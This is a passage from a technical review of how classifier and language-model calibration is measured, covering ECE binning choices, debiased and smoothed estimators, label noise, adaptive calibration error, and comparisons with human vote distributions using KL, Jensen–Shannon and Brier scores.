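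Some researchers include a bin's upper edge, and others include its lower edge. When two bins meet at 0.9, Guo et al. and Kumar et al. put a confidence of exactly 0.9 in the bin below, whereas *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) puts it in the bin above. When a model uses only a few confidence values, it is simpler to group identical confidences instead of using bins, as DeGroot and Fienberg did for weather forecasters.

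In *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022), Błasiok and colleagues propose a measure without these jumps. This measure, the distance from calibration, is the smallest average change to a model's predictions that would make it perfectly calibrated. In the example with 0.799 and 0.801, the distance is at most 0.001, because moving every confidence back to 0.80 restores calibration.

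*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that calculating the distance exactly is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. The amount of data needed to estimate it also grows at least with the square root of the number of possible inputs, and that number is enormous for photographs or sentences. Błasiok and colleagues identify substitutes that need only the predictions and outcomes, but these are imprecise. The best possible guarantee is quadratic, so, ignoring constants, a score of 0.01 could correspond to a distance as large as 0.1.

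### Debiased and smoothed estimates

No estimator of calibration error works for every model. Chatterjee and Barber adapt a proof that any formula, however much data it uses, has cases where its average result is far from the truth. For a model whose probabilities cover a range around 0.5, the squared error can be off by at least 0.125. In the difficult cases, accuracy swings up and down between almost identical confidences. Every alternative to ECE must therefore assume, in some form, that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence.

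Debiased estimators keep the bins and subtract the expected noise. For squared gaps, the correction in each bin is a(1 − a)/(n − 1), where a is the observed accuracy and n is the number of predictions in the bin. Meteorologists developed this method. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of predictions it needs to estimate the binned error to within a constant factor grows with √B for B bins, rather than with B as it does without the correction.

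ECE itself has no such simple formula, because it uses absolute gaps. Kumar and colleagues suggest simulating new accuracies around the observed ones, measuring how much this raises the score, and subtracting the increase. This method, which they call a heuristic, brought estimates much closer to the reference value in their tests on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but it does not remove all the noise. If a calibrated model has an expected ECE of 0.042 from noise alone, the extra noise raises it to √2 × 0.042, or about 0.059. Subtracting the increase leaves about 0.025, although the true error is zero. Debiasing also does not correct for cancellation, because it estimates the binned error, not the true error.

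At each confidence level, smoothed estimators average the outcomes of nearby predictions instead of using bins, and give the nearest predictions the most weight. The width of this neighbourhood has the same role as the width of a bin. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, one such estimator had the least bias of those tested when the model was perfectly calibrated, but much more bias than the others in the realistic cases.

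SmoothECE, by Błasiok and Nakkiran, sets the width automatically. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that it averages the differences between outcomes and confidences using a bell curve, and chooses the width that equals the resulting score. The neighbourhood is therefore wider for worse-calibrated models. The review also notes that another measure has the same name, and that a third is called "smooth calibration error". *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) had to reduce its test data to 5,000 points to plot SmoothECE because of memory limits.

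*How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) adds random noise to the model's raw scores before converting them to probabilities, which makes the calibration error continuous. The typical error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nσ), where n is the number of predictions and σ is the amount of noise added. Halving σ follows the original model more closely but requires twice as many predictions for the same precision.

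### Estimates from held-out data

Binned ECE uses the same outcomes to decide whether each bin is overconfident or underconfident and to measure the gap, so noise always counts as error. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) introduce V-ECE, which uses separate data for the two steps. It fits a curve from confidence to accuracy on part of the test set. On the rest, it adds outcome minus confidence where the curve is above the confidence, subtracts it where the curve is below, and averages the results.

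In the example with confidences of 0.82 and 0.88, a curve that correctly shows underconfidence at 0.82 and overconfidence at 0.88 gives an expected score of 0.10, the true error. A curve that wrongly shows underconfidence at both gives 0.10/2 − 0.10/2 = 0. Mistakes in the curve can only lower the expected score, so V-ECE is on average a lower bound on the true error. The expected score equals the true error if the curve gets the direction of every gap right, even if it gets the sizes wrong.

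Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on 176 real two-class models. They replaced the real outcomes with random ones drawn from a fitted accuracy curve, so they knew the true errors. Most estimators that use the same outcomes twice overestimated the error on 69% to 98% of the simulated datasets, while versions of V-ECE overestimated it on 13% to 34%. The standard version recovered 84% of the true error in the median case. It takes about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 predictions on a laptop because it fits many decision trees.

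For two-class models, V-ECE was statistically tied in accuracy with ECE using 15 equally filled bins, and estimators that use the outcomes twice were better than V-ECE at ranking models by calibration error. V-ECE had a much clearer advantage in measuring errors in the probabilities of all classes in tasks with three or more classes.

### Comparing neighbouring predictions

Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE needs neither bins nor a fitted curve. It sorts the predictions by confidence and multiplies each difference between outcome and confidence by the next one in the list:

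rankECE = (1/n) Σ_i (c_i − p_i)(c_{i+1} − p_{i+1})

Here c_i is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and p_i is the confidence. Neighbours in the sorted list have nearly the same confidence, so the expected difference c_i − p_i is nearly the same for both. If confidence is 0.10 too high for both, the expected product of their differences is about (−0.10) × (−0.10) = 0.01. If the model is calibrated, positive and negative products cancel on average, so rankECE avoids the upward bias of binned scores. Its expected value never exceeds the true squared error and falls short of it by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total amount by which the expected difference rises and falls as confidence goes from 0 to 1.

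The two authors compared RankECE with binned scores on simulated data and on four sentiment classifiers applied to Amazon reviews, in samples of n = 100 to 10,000. They tried 10, √n, n^(1/3) and n/20 bins. No binning rule did well everywhere. With n/20 bins, each bin has about 20 predictions at any sample size, so larger samples don't remove the noise. With 10 bins, the score missed much of the error when accuracy rose and fell quickly. RankECE was closer to the reference value across the four classifiers, although for real reviews this reference was a debiased binned estimate from 50,000 reviews.

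A single rankECE result can still be far off. For a calibrated model with 1,000 predictions near 0.75, the score's standard deviation is 0.75 × 0.25/√1000, or about 0.006. A constant gap of 0.077 would also produce an expected score of about 0.006, so rankECE could easily miss it. It also misses miscalibration that alternates so quickly that neighbouring predictions often err in opposite directions.

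### What a report of ECE should state

Two ECE scores are comparable only if the researchers calculated them in the same way on similar amounts of data. A report should give:

- the number of test predictions, and which label counts as correct
- the number of bins, whether they have equal widths or equal numbers of predictions, and where a confidence on an edge goes
- whether the score uses only the top class, and whether it uses absolute or squared gaps
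- any debiasing or smoothing, with its settings
- accuracy and mean confidence, which give the lower bound on ECE
- the average ECE of a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences and bins, which one can find by simulating random outcomes

Some recent papers state which estimator they use. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), for example, uses ECE-sweep for all its calibration results to reduce the bias from binning.

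Comparing each ECE with the average score of a perfectly calibrated model can reverse the impression given by the raw scores. Suppose one model has an ECE of 0.03 on 1,000 predictions and another has an ECE of 0.02 on 10,000, both with confidences near 0.75 and 15 equally filled bins. A perfectly calibrated model would average 0.042 on 1,000 predictions and 0.013 on 10,000. The first model's score is therefore no evidence of miscalibration, but the second's is, because a perfectly calibrated model would rarely score as high as 0.02 on 10,000 predictions.

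## How high-confidence predictions dominate the score

An accurate model gives most of its predictions a confidence close to 1, so with equal-width bins most of them fall into the top one or two. ECE weights each bin by the number of predictions in it, so these bins largely determine the score. Nixon and colleagues note that when researchers use 10 to 20 bins, one or two typically contribute the most.

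### Why predictions crowd into the top bins

If an accurate model is calibrated, most of its confidences must be close to 1. Suppose a calibrated model is right 97% of the time. Its mean confidence is then 0.97, which is 0.03 below 1. Each prediction with confidence at or below 0.9 is at least 0.1 below 1, so at most 30% of predictions can be that low. With ten equal-width bins, at least 70% of predictions must therefore fall in the top bin. At 99% accuracy, the minimum rises to 90%.

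The curves that Roelofs and colleagues fitted to real image classifiers show the same crowding. The curve for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 puts about 93% of predictions in the highest of 15 confidence bins. The curve for a 152-layer network on ImageNet, a harder task, puts about 59% there.

Overconfidence has the same effect on less accurate models. *UniJev* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) compares models that choose an answer from a list. The table gives results for four of them on 1,858 questions about images. Valen is an openly available model built for this task, and Gemma 4 is a general-purpose model. The team trained the first of the other two with label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct answer at 0.9 instead of 1, then trained that model further with rewards to produce the second.

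| Model | Accuracy | Share of predictions above 0.95 | Mean confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valen | 93.7% | 80% | −0.005 | 0.007 |
| Gemma 4 | 84.6% | 88% | +0.123 | 0.124 |
| Label smoothing | 83.3% | 3% | −0.054 | 0.060 |
| Label smoothing, then rewards | 84.2% | 82% | +0.099 | 0.099 |

Valen is highly confident because it is usually right. Gemma 4 is even more confident but makes more than twice as many errors. For Gemma 4 and the reward-trained model, ECE almost equals its lower bound, the difference between mean confidence and accuracy.

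Erol (2026) reports an extreme case in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*. A compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, had a confidence of about 0.999 on all 2,000 questions in one test but got 55.6% right. Every prediction fell into the top bin, and the ECE was 0.443. Erol calculated confidence by averaging the probabilities of the tokens (words or parts of words) in each answer, and warns that this partly measures how fluent the answer is. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) gives one reason such probabilities are close to 1: language models learn to predict the next token, not to estimate whether a finished answer is correct.

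Similarly, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that the guard models Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard, which check messages for harmful content, made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence.

### What the size weighting does

Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions in three groups, each in its own bin.

| Predictions | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
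|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| 900 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.003 |

The ECE is 0.021, and 86% of it comes from the 9,000 confident predictions. Halving the small gap between their confidence and accuracy would lower the ECE by 0.009, while removing the gap of 0.30 would lower it by only 0.003.

This weighting makes sense if all errors matter equally. The 9,000 confident predictions include 180 more errors than their confidence implies, while the 100 predictions at 0.65 include only 30 more. But the average is misleading for anyone who relies on those 100 predictions, which might all concern one rare disease. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) similarly points out that a single wildly wrong prediction may hardly change ECE.

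Two other measures highlight serious errors. Maximum calibration error, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests for risk-averse uses, would be 0.30 in the example, based on just 100 predictions. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) also reports the share of all guard model predictions that are wrong with a confidence above 90%. That share is 2.7% in the example, and would still be 0.9% if the 9,000 predictions were perfectly calibrated, so it depends on accuracy as well as calibration.

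An accurate model can also have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns of this when confidence is uniformly high. For example, a model that is right 97% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.99 has an ECE of only 0.02. Valen also has a low ECE, but its confidence does distinguish them. If one picks a correct and an incorrect answer at random, the correct one has the higher confidence about 96% of the time.

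### Small gaps near certainty

ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, which can be tiny when confidence is near 1 even if the model badly underestimates its error rate. For example, a model with a confidence of 0.999 and an accuracy of 0.99 makes ten times as many errors as its confidence implies, but the gap is only 0.009. A model with a confidence of 0.600 and an accuracy of 0.591 has the same gap but makes only about 2% more errors than implied.

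Compared with stating the true accuracy, the average negative log-likelihood per prediction is 0.014 higher in the first case and 0.00017 higher in the second, a more than 80-fold difference. Nixon and colleagues note that for rare events, such as accidents or some diseases, the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 may matter most. They suggest that calibration measures for such uses should give more weight to probabilities near 0 and 1.

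Detecting this tenfold difference in error rate takes about 300 predictions at 0.999 confidence, if two or more errors count as evidence of miscalibration. A calibrated model would make 0.3 errors on average, and two or more about 4% of the time, which is the false alarm rate. A model with an accuracy of 0.99 would make three on average, and two or more about 80% of the time, which is the chance of detection. Estimating the error rate precisely takes more predictions, because three errors in 300 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

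Detecting smaller differences takes far more data. With the same chances of a false alarm and of detection, it takes roughly 9,000 predictions to distinguish an accuracy of 0.998 from a confidence of 0.999. Detecting the gap of 0.009 at a confidence of 0.600 would take about 18,000, because outcomes vary much more at that confidence.

These figures assume that the predictions at 0.999 are alone in their bin. Suppose the top bin also holds 3,000 calibrated predictions at 0.95. These produce about 150 errors, and chance typically moves that number up or down by 12. The 2.7 extra errors among the 300 predictions at 0.999 would be undetectable.

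Bins based on odds solve this problem. *Soft information from neural-network logits and correlation-aware matching gaps* (2026), a study of error correction for quantum computers, uses bins one decibel wide. On this scale, 10 decibels means odds of 10 to 1, 20 means 100 to 1, and 30 means 1,000 to 1. About 20 bins therefore cover confidences from 0.909 to 0.999. With ten bins of equal width, all of these confidences would fall in the top bin. Such fine bins need a lot of data, and the study had 100 million runs for one configuration.

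### Wrong labels in the test set

Incorrect test labels can create gaps of the same size. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy a on K classes will have an observed accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e/(K − 1)

The first term covers correct answers with correct labels. The second covers wrong answers that match a wrong label, and it is negligible when a is close to 1.

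Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong. A perfectly calibrated model with a confidence of 0.999 then has an observed accuracy of about 0.989, so it appears to make eleven times as many errors as its confidence implies. The test with 300 predictions would raise a false alarm about 84% of the time. More data would make false alarms more likely, because the gap comes from wrong labels rather than chance.

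A model with a true accuracy of 0.99 would have an observed accuracy of about 0.980. Researchers could distinguish it from the calibrated model with about 1,000 predictions if they knew that exactly 1% of the labels were wrong. If the label error rate could be as high as 2%, they could not tell the two apart with any amount of data.

If 1% of the labels in the 10,000-prediction example were wrong, the top group's observed accuracy of 0.97 would correspond to a true accuracy of about 0.98. The true gap between confidence and accuracy would be 0.01, so the wrong labels would account for about half of the group's contribution to ECE. Lowering the model's confidence to match the observed accuracy would make it underconfident.

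Real label errors are not random, and whether a label is wrong is often debatable. In one item from Wang and colleagues, the writer feels "restless and frustrated" in the way that people recovering from illness do, and the dataset labels the emotion as fear. All seven versions of the team's model compared on this item answered anger, with confidences from 67% to 100%, and ECE counts all seven answers as errors.

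### Equal-mass bins

Sorting the predictions by confidence and splitting the list into equal parts produces equal-mass bins, the equally filled bins from the previous section. These bins are narrower where predictions are denser.

Equal-mass bins are narrow near 1, so underconfident and overconfident predictions there are less likely to share a bin and cancel out. They also avoid nearly empty bins, whose gaps are mostly noise. Roelofs and colleagues found that all three binned estimators they tested had less bias with equal-mass bins. The advantage was greater on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet, where confidences are less crowded. Kumar and colleagues rely on equal-mass bins for their proof that researchers can measure calibration error efficiently.

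*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) uses equal-mass bins to keep predictions from concentrating in a few bins. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) also uses them, dividing 1,000 multiple-choice questions into 11 bins of about 91 each. Switching to equal-mass bins does not always change the conclusion. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), the ECE of content moderation models ranged from 0.127 to 0.368, and equal-mass bins put the models in the same order.

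Equal-mass bins do not reduce the influence of confident predictions, because every prediction still has the same weight. In the 10,000-prediction example, nine of ten equal-mass bins would hold the predictions at 0.99, and those nine bins together would still contribute 0.018.

The tenth bin would hold everything else, with confidences from 0.65 to 0.75. Merging the two groups does no harm if the 900 predictions at 0.75 are calibrated. But if the model were underconfident by 0.05 on those 900, the errors would partly cancel, and the two groups would contribute 0.0015 in total, compared with 0.0075 in separate bins.

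With real models, bins in the sparse region can be much wider. Gemma 4 answered the 764 text questions from Wang and colleagues with confidence above 0.95 on 94% of them. With 15 equal-mass bins, the lowest bin would contain every prediction below 0.95, and the other 14 would all lie between 0.95 and 1. The model trained with label smoothing had only 5% of its text predictions above 0.95, too few to fill one bin.

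The bin edges therefore differ between models, so the gap in the tenth bin is measured over different confidences for each model. *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) raises both problems in a study of heart-rhythm detection from wearable sensors. Nixon and colleagues suggest using many more bins or dropping predictions that are too far from their neighbours, but more bins make the score harder to interpret.

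### Adaptive calibration error and tiny probabilities

Adaptive calibration error (ACE), which Nixon and colleagues introduced, applies equal-mass bins to the probabilities of every class:

ACE = (1/(KR)) Σ_k Σ_r |acc(r, k) − conf(r, k)|

Here K is the number of classes and R is the number of bins for each class. For class k, ACE sorts all items by the probability the model gives to that class. In bin r, conf(r, k) is the mean of those probabilities, and acc(r, k) is the share of items whose correct label is k. ACE therefore includes the second and third most likely classes, which ECE ignores.

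With many classes, however, most of these probabilities are almost zero. Suppose a classifier sorts 50,000 images into 1,000 classes with 50 images each, and predicts each class 50 times. It always gives its top class a probability of 0.90 and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999 classes. It is right 80% of the time, so its ECE is 0.10.

With 15 bins per class, each bin holds about 3,333 images. For each class, the top bin contains the 50 images with a probability of 0.90 and nearly 3,300 with a probability of about 0.0001. The gap is about 0.0014 in that bin and about 0.0001 in each of the other 14. Ignoring chance variation, ACE is about 0.0002, which is 500 times smaller than ECE, even though every confidence is 0.10 too high.

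Thresholded adaptive calibration error (TACE) leaves out probabilities below a cutoff such as 0.01 or 0.001. In the example, only the 50 probabilities of 0.90 would remain for each class, and every gap would be 0.10, aside from random variation. But 15 bins would hold only three or four predictions each, and noise would roughly double the score.

The cutoff also removes information about rare events. On average, ten images in each class have a probability of about 0.0001 for their correct class, and these cases occur twice as often as the model predicts. TACE cannot detect this error. The cutoff can also affect comparisons between models. Pavlovic cites work from 2020 in which the rankings of models by ACE and TACE depended on the number of bins and the cutoff.

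## Comparing a model's probabilities with the spread of human votes

ECE and its variants, including adaptive calibration error, treat one label per item as correct. Comparing a model's whole distribution with people's vote shares avoids this, works on one item at a time and needs no bins. But it needs many votes per item. Few datasets have them, and most of the research uses ChaosNLI or CIFAR-10H.

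### ChaosNLI and CIFAR-10H

Nie and colleagues collected 464,500 votes for ChaosNLI, 100 on each of 4,645 items. The items include 1,514 sentence pairs from SNLI and 1,599 from MultiNLI, all pairs on which only three of the five original votes agreed. The other 1,532 items are the whole development set of αNLI, a two-class task in which people read the beginning and end of a short story and choose which of two sentences better explains what happened in between.

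The team tested annotators on items with an obvious answer, because screening them by how often they agreed with each other would have removed the disagreement it wanted to measure. An item counted as obvious if more than 95% of an earlier group of 50 people had given it the same label. Annotators had to label five of these items correctly before they could start, and about one in ten of their later items was a hidden test. For sentence pairs, about 40% of annotators failed the first test, and the team later blocked about 14% for making too many errors.

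The SNLI and MultiNLI parts of ChaosNLI contain far more disagreement than the datasets they come from. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 new votes on each of 100 SNLI items whose five original labels all matched. The average entropy of the votes, a measure of how spread out they are, was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI part of ChaosNLI and a maximum of 1.58 for three classes. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) also warns that the sample overrepresents disagreement. A model's average score on these items therefore does not show how well it would match people on SNLI as a whole.

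CIFAR-10H provides human votes for all 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, which are photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog and truck. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) asked 2,571 people to classify 200 images each and dropped 14 who failed too many attention checks, leaving 511,400 votes, or about 51 per image. Some images are hard to recognise because they are only 32 pixels wide, and about 30% of the images account for most of the disagreement. Averages over CIFAR-10H therefore mostly reflect easy items, unlike averages over ChaosNLI, where most of the sentence pairs are disputed.

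### KL divergence

KL divergence measures how badly one distribution stands in for another. If h_k is the share of votes for class k, and p_k is the model's probability for that class, the divergence from the human distribution to the model's is

KL(h‖p) = Σ_k h_k log(h_k / p_k)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the two distributions match exactly and positive otherwise. The table shows the calculation for the 62/25/13 item and a model that is too confident in "entailment".

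| Class | Vote share | Model | Share × log(share / model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.62 | 0.90 | −0.231 |
| Neutral | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.318 |
| Contradiction | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.191 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.278 |

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, interpret KL divergence as expected excess surprisal. The surprisal of a vote is −log of the probability the model gave to the chosen class. Over the 100 votes, the model's surprisal averages 1.186 nats. A model that reproduced the vote shares would average 0.908, so the excess is 0.278 nats. The overconfident model typically gives a person's answer about 24% less probability than the vote shares do, since e^(−0.278) is about 0.76.

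The average surprisal is the cross-entropy between the votes and the model, and its lowest possible value is the entropy of the votes:

−Σ_k h_k log p_k = −Σ_k h_k log h_k + KL(h‖p)

Cross-entropy is KL divergence plus the entropy of the human votes, which does not depend on the model. The two measures therefore rank models in the same order on the same items, and training on either has the same effect. A model that matches the vote distribution exactly has a KL divergence of zero, but its cross-entropy equals the entropy of the votes.

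KL divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a class that anyone chose. One such item makes the average over the dataset infinite. A class without votes adds nothing to the divergence, because 0 × log 0 is treated as zero. *Going Beyond One-Hot Encoding in Classification* (Koller, Kauermann and Zhu, 2022), which trains a network on ten expert votes per satellite image, states this convention. Softmax never produces an exact zero in theory, but rounding can, and so can a language model that writes out its probabilities as round numbers.

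The usual remedy is smoothing, which mixes the model's distribution with a small amount ε of a uniform one:

p′_k = (1 − ε) p_k + ε/K

Smoothing the predictions makes the score finite, but its size depends on ε. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.80, 0.20 and 0 to the same item. The KL divergence is 0.38 with ε = 0.01 and 0.97 with ε = 0.0001. Researchers who smooth their predictions should therefore report the value of ε.

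### The direction of KL divergence

Swapping the two distributions gives reverse KL divergence, KL(p‖h), which weights each class by the model's probability instead of the vote share. For the overconfident model it is 0.202 nats, compared with 0.278 for forward KL.

Singh and colleagues argue that only forward KL suits human votes. They write that, for vote shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, reverse KL is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the first class. This is wrong, because reverse KL is then log(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, and its minimum is zero. Both directions reach that minimum only when the model's probabilities exactly match the vote shares.

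When a model cannot output the human distribution, reverse KL can favour putting nearly all the probability on one class. For example, if people split 49/49/2 and the model can output only (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) or a third for each class, reverse KL favours the first.

| Output | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| A third each | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Forward KL is lower for the even spread, because the confident output gives almost no probability to a class that half the people chose. Reverse KL is slightly lower for the confident output, because the even spread puts a third of its probability on a class that hardly anyone chose. On a single item, a softmax classifier is not limited to these two outputs, since it can approximate any split arbitrarily closely.

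Two better reasons favor the forward direction. Reverse KL is infinite whenever the model gives any probability to a class without votes, so every softmax model would have an infinite score on the item about the marathon runner, where all 100 people chose "entailment". Forward KL also corresponds to the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use in training.

### Total variation, Jensen–Shannon and the Brier score

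Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(h, p) = ½ Σ_k |h_k − p_k|

For the overconfident model, the distance is (0.28 + 0.18 + 0.10)/2 = 0.28. This is also the model's largest error in the probability of any class or group of classes, here the 28 extra percentage points on "entailment". The distance stays between 0 and 1 even when the model outputs zeros. Baan and colleagues calculate it for each item to see both a model's average error and how its errors vary across a dataset.

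Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, m = (h + p)/2:

JS(h, p) = ½ KL(h‖m) + ½ KL(p‖m)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is always finite because the average of the two distributions is above zero wherever either one is. Swapping the two distributions doesn't change it. Its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which Nie and colleagues use as their main measure. Many papers abbreviate both the divergence and the distance as "JSD". The maximum distance is 1 with base-2 logarithms but 0.83 with natural ones, so scores from different papers may be on different scales.

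The Brier score against vote shares is Σ_k (p_k − h_k)², the sum of the squared differences between the model's probability p_k for each label k and the share h_k of human votes for that label. Squaring gives more weight to a few large differences than to many small ones.

The next table compares the overconfident model with the one that gives "contradiction" no probability at all. Lower is better on every measure.

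| Measure | Model: 0.90 / 0.07 / 0.03 | Model: 0.80 / 0.20 / 0 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, human to model | 0.28 | Infinite |
| Total variation distance | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance (natural logs) | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Brier score against vote shares | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The model with the zero is clearly closer to the votes under total variation and the Brier score. It ranks last under KL divergence because it assigns zero probability to an answer that 13 people gave. KL divergence is therefore the better choice if missing a minority view would be a serious failure, while the other two measures are better if the shares only need to be about right.

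### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule S(p, y) scores a probability forecast p after a single outcome y, which here is one person's label. The rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities:

Σ_y h_y S(p, y) ≥ Σ_y h_y S(h, y), for every p

This form applies to rules where lower scores are better. The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = h. A model trained or selected with a strictly proper rule therefore cannot improve its average score by outputting anything other than the true distribution.

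The logarithmic score, −log p_y, is strictly proper. The expected penalty for reporting p instead of h is exactly KL(h‖p). The Brier score for a single vote, Σ_k (p_k − y_k)², is also strictly proper, where y_k is 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others. Its expected value is

Σ_k (p_k − h_k)² + Σ_k h_k (1 − h_k)

The second sum depends only on the human votes, so the model can lower only the first, which is the Brier score against vote shares. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because every forecast with the same top class gets the same score.

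Total variation distance is not a proper scoring rule in this sense, although Baan and colleagues describe it as one. Measured against a single vote, the distance is 1 − p_y, and a model can lower its expected value by giving the most common label more probability than its share of the votes. The table gives the expected scores for one random vote on the 62/25/13 item.

| Forecast | Logarithmic score | Brier score | Total variation |
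|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 / 0.25 / 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 1 / 0 / 0 | Infinite | 0.76 | 0.38 |

Total variation distance is lowest when a model's probabilities match the human distribution, provided researchers know that distribution exactly. If they estimate it from only a few votes per item, the distance can favour a model that is too certain. This distortion is small with 100 votes per item, as in ChaosNLI. The logarithmic and Brier scores avoid it because, even with few votes, they favour on average the probabilities that match the human distribution.

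### What the first comparisons found

CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI established this kind of evaluation for images and text. Nie and colleagues, who built ChaosNLI, credit earlier work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who collected 50 graded judgements per sentence pair in 2019.

Peterson and colleagues argue that if the labels a model is scored against come from people, its expected logarithmic loss is its cross-entropy with the human distribution. Training on the majority label is then ideal only if everyone agrees. In one experiment in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, they took eight networks already trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and trained them further on CIFAR-10H. They trained each network on 9,000 images and tested it on the other 1,000, repeating this ten times with different splits. The table gives the cross-entropy with the human votes on the held-out images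 for three of the networks.

| Network | Before further training | After training on original labels | After training on average votes per class | After training on votes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Wide ResNet | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Shake-Shake | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

Training on the average votes for each class can teach a network that people confuse cats with dogs, but not which cats look like dogs. Training on each image's own votes matched human votes better for all eight networks, so the networks learned something about individual images. Drawing one random vote each time an image was used in training worked about as well as using the full vote shares, as one would expect if both methods minimise the same expected loss.

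Networks that fit the original labels better did not always match the human votes better. Before the further training, Shake-Shake had the lowest cross-entropy of the eight networks with the original labels, but three others matched the votes better.

Nie and colleagues found a larger gap on ChaosNLI. They trained nine language models on more than 900,000 sentence pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI, using a single label for each pair, and compared the models' softmax probabilities with the 100 human votes on each ChaosNLI item. For reference, they scored a baseline that gives every class the same probability, and a second group of 100 people who labelled 200 items in each part of ChaosNLI. The table shows accuracy against the majority label from the original 100 votes.

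| Source of the distribution | SNLI part: JS distance | SNLI part: KL | SNLI part: accuracy | MultiNLI part: JS distance | MultiNLI part: KL | MultiNLI part: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.383 | 0.546 | – | 0.302 | 0.356 | – |
| DistilBERT | 0.244 | 0.468 | 70% | 0.313 | 0.665 | 51% |
| BERT-base | 0.235 | 0.481 | 73% | 0.306 | 0.720 | 56% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.221 | 0.494 | 79% | 0.311 | 0.870 | 64% |
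| Second group of people | 0.061 | 0.041 | 94% | 0.070 | 0.038 | 86% |

The second group's distance is close to the minimum anyone could expect, since two samples of 100 votes from the same population would differ by roughly 0.06 through chance alone. On the MultiNLI part, all nine models had a higher KL divergence than the baseline that assigns equal probability to every label. RoBERTa-large had the highest accuracy on both parts, but DistilBERT, the least accurate of the nine, had the lowest KL divergence on both.

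The αNLI part shows how sensitive KL divergence is to probabilities near zero. BERT-base had almost the same Jensen–Shannon distance as the baseline (both 0.321), but its KL divergence was 3.80, compared with the baseline's 0.41. On an item with an even split between two answers, a KL divergence of 3.80 means the model gave one answer a probability of about 1 in 8,000.

Training on majority labels can make a model more accurate while moving its probabilities further from the spread of human votes. *SHALA-LLM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked a language model with 7 billion parameters to write out its probabilities for ChaosNLI items. Rewarding the model for the probability it gave the majority label raised its accuracy from 60% to 70%, but its Jensen–Shannon distance from the votes rose from 0.375 to 0.477. When the reward depended on that distance, with more weight on disputed items,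 the distance fell to 0.181 and accuracy reached 77%.

Models match human votes least well on the items where people disagree most. Nie and colleagues found that accuracy fell from about 90% on the items with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least, and that the Jensen–Shannon distance grew. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports the same pattern for a panel of nine language models with one vote each. The panel's average total variation distance from the ChaosNLI votes was 0.19 on the third of items with the lowest human entropy, 0.26 on the middle third and 0.35 on the highest third. Part of this rise is due to chance, because nine people drawn at random would differ from the true shares by about 0.17 on an item with a 62/25/13 split, but would match them exactly on a unanimous item.

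### Entropy correlation

A model can lower its average KL divergence by becoming less confident on every item, without learning which items people disagree about. Entropy correlation tests for that knowledge. It takes the entropy of the model's distribution on each item,

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

and the entropy of the votes on the same item, and calculates the Pearson correlation between the two across all items. A correlation of 1 means that the two entropies rise and fall together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

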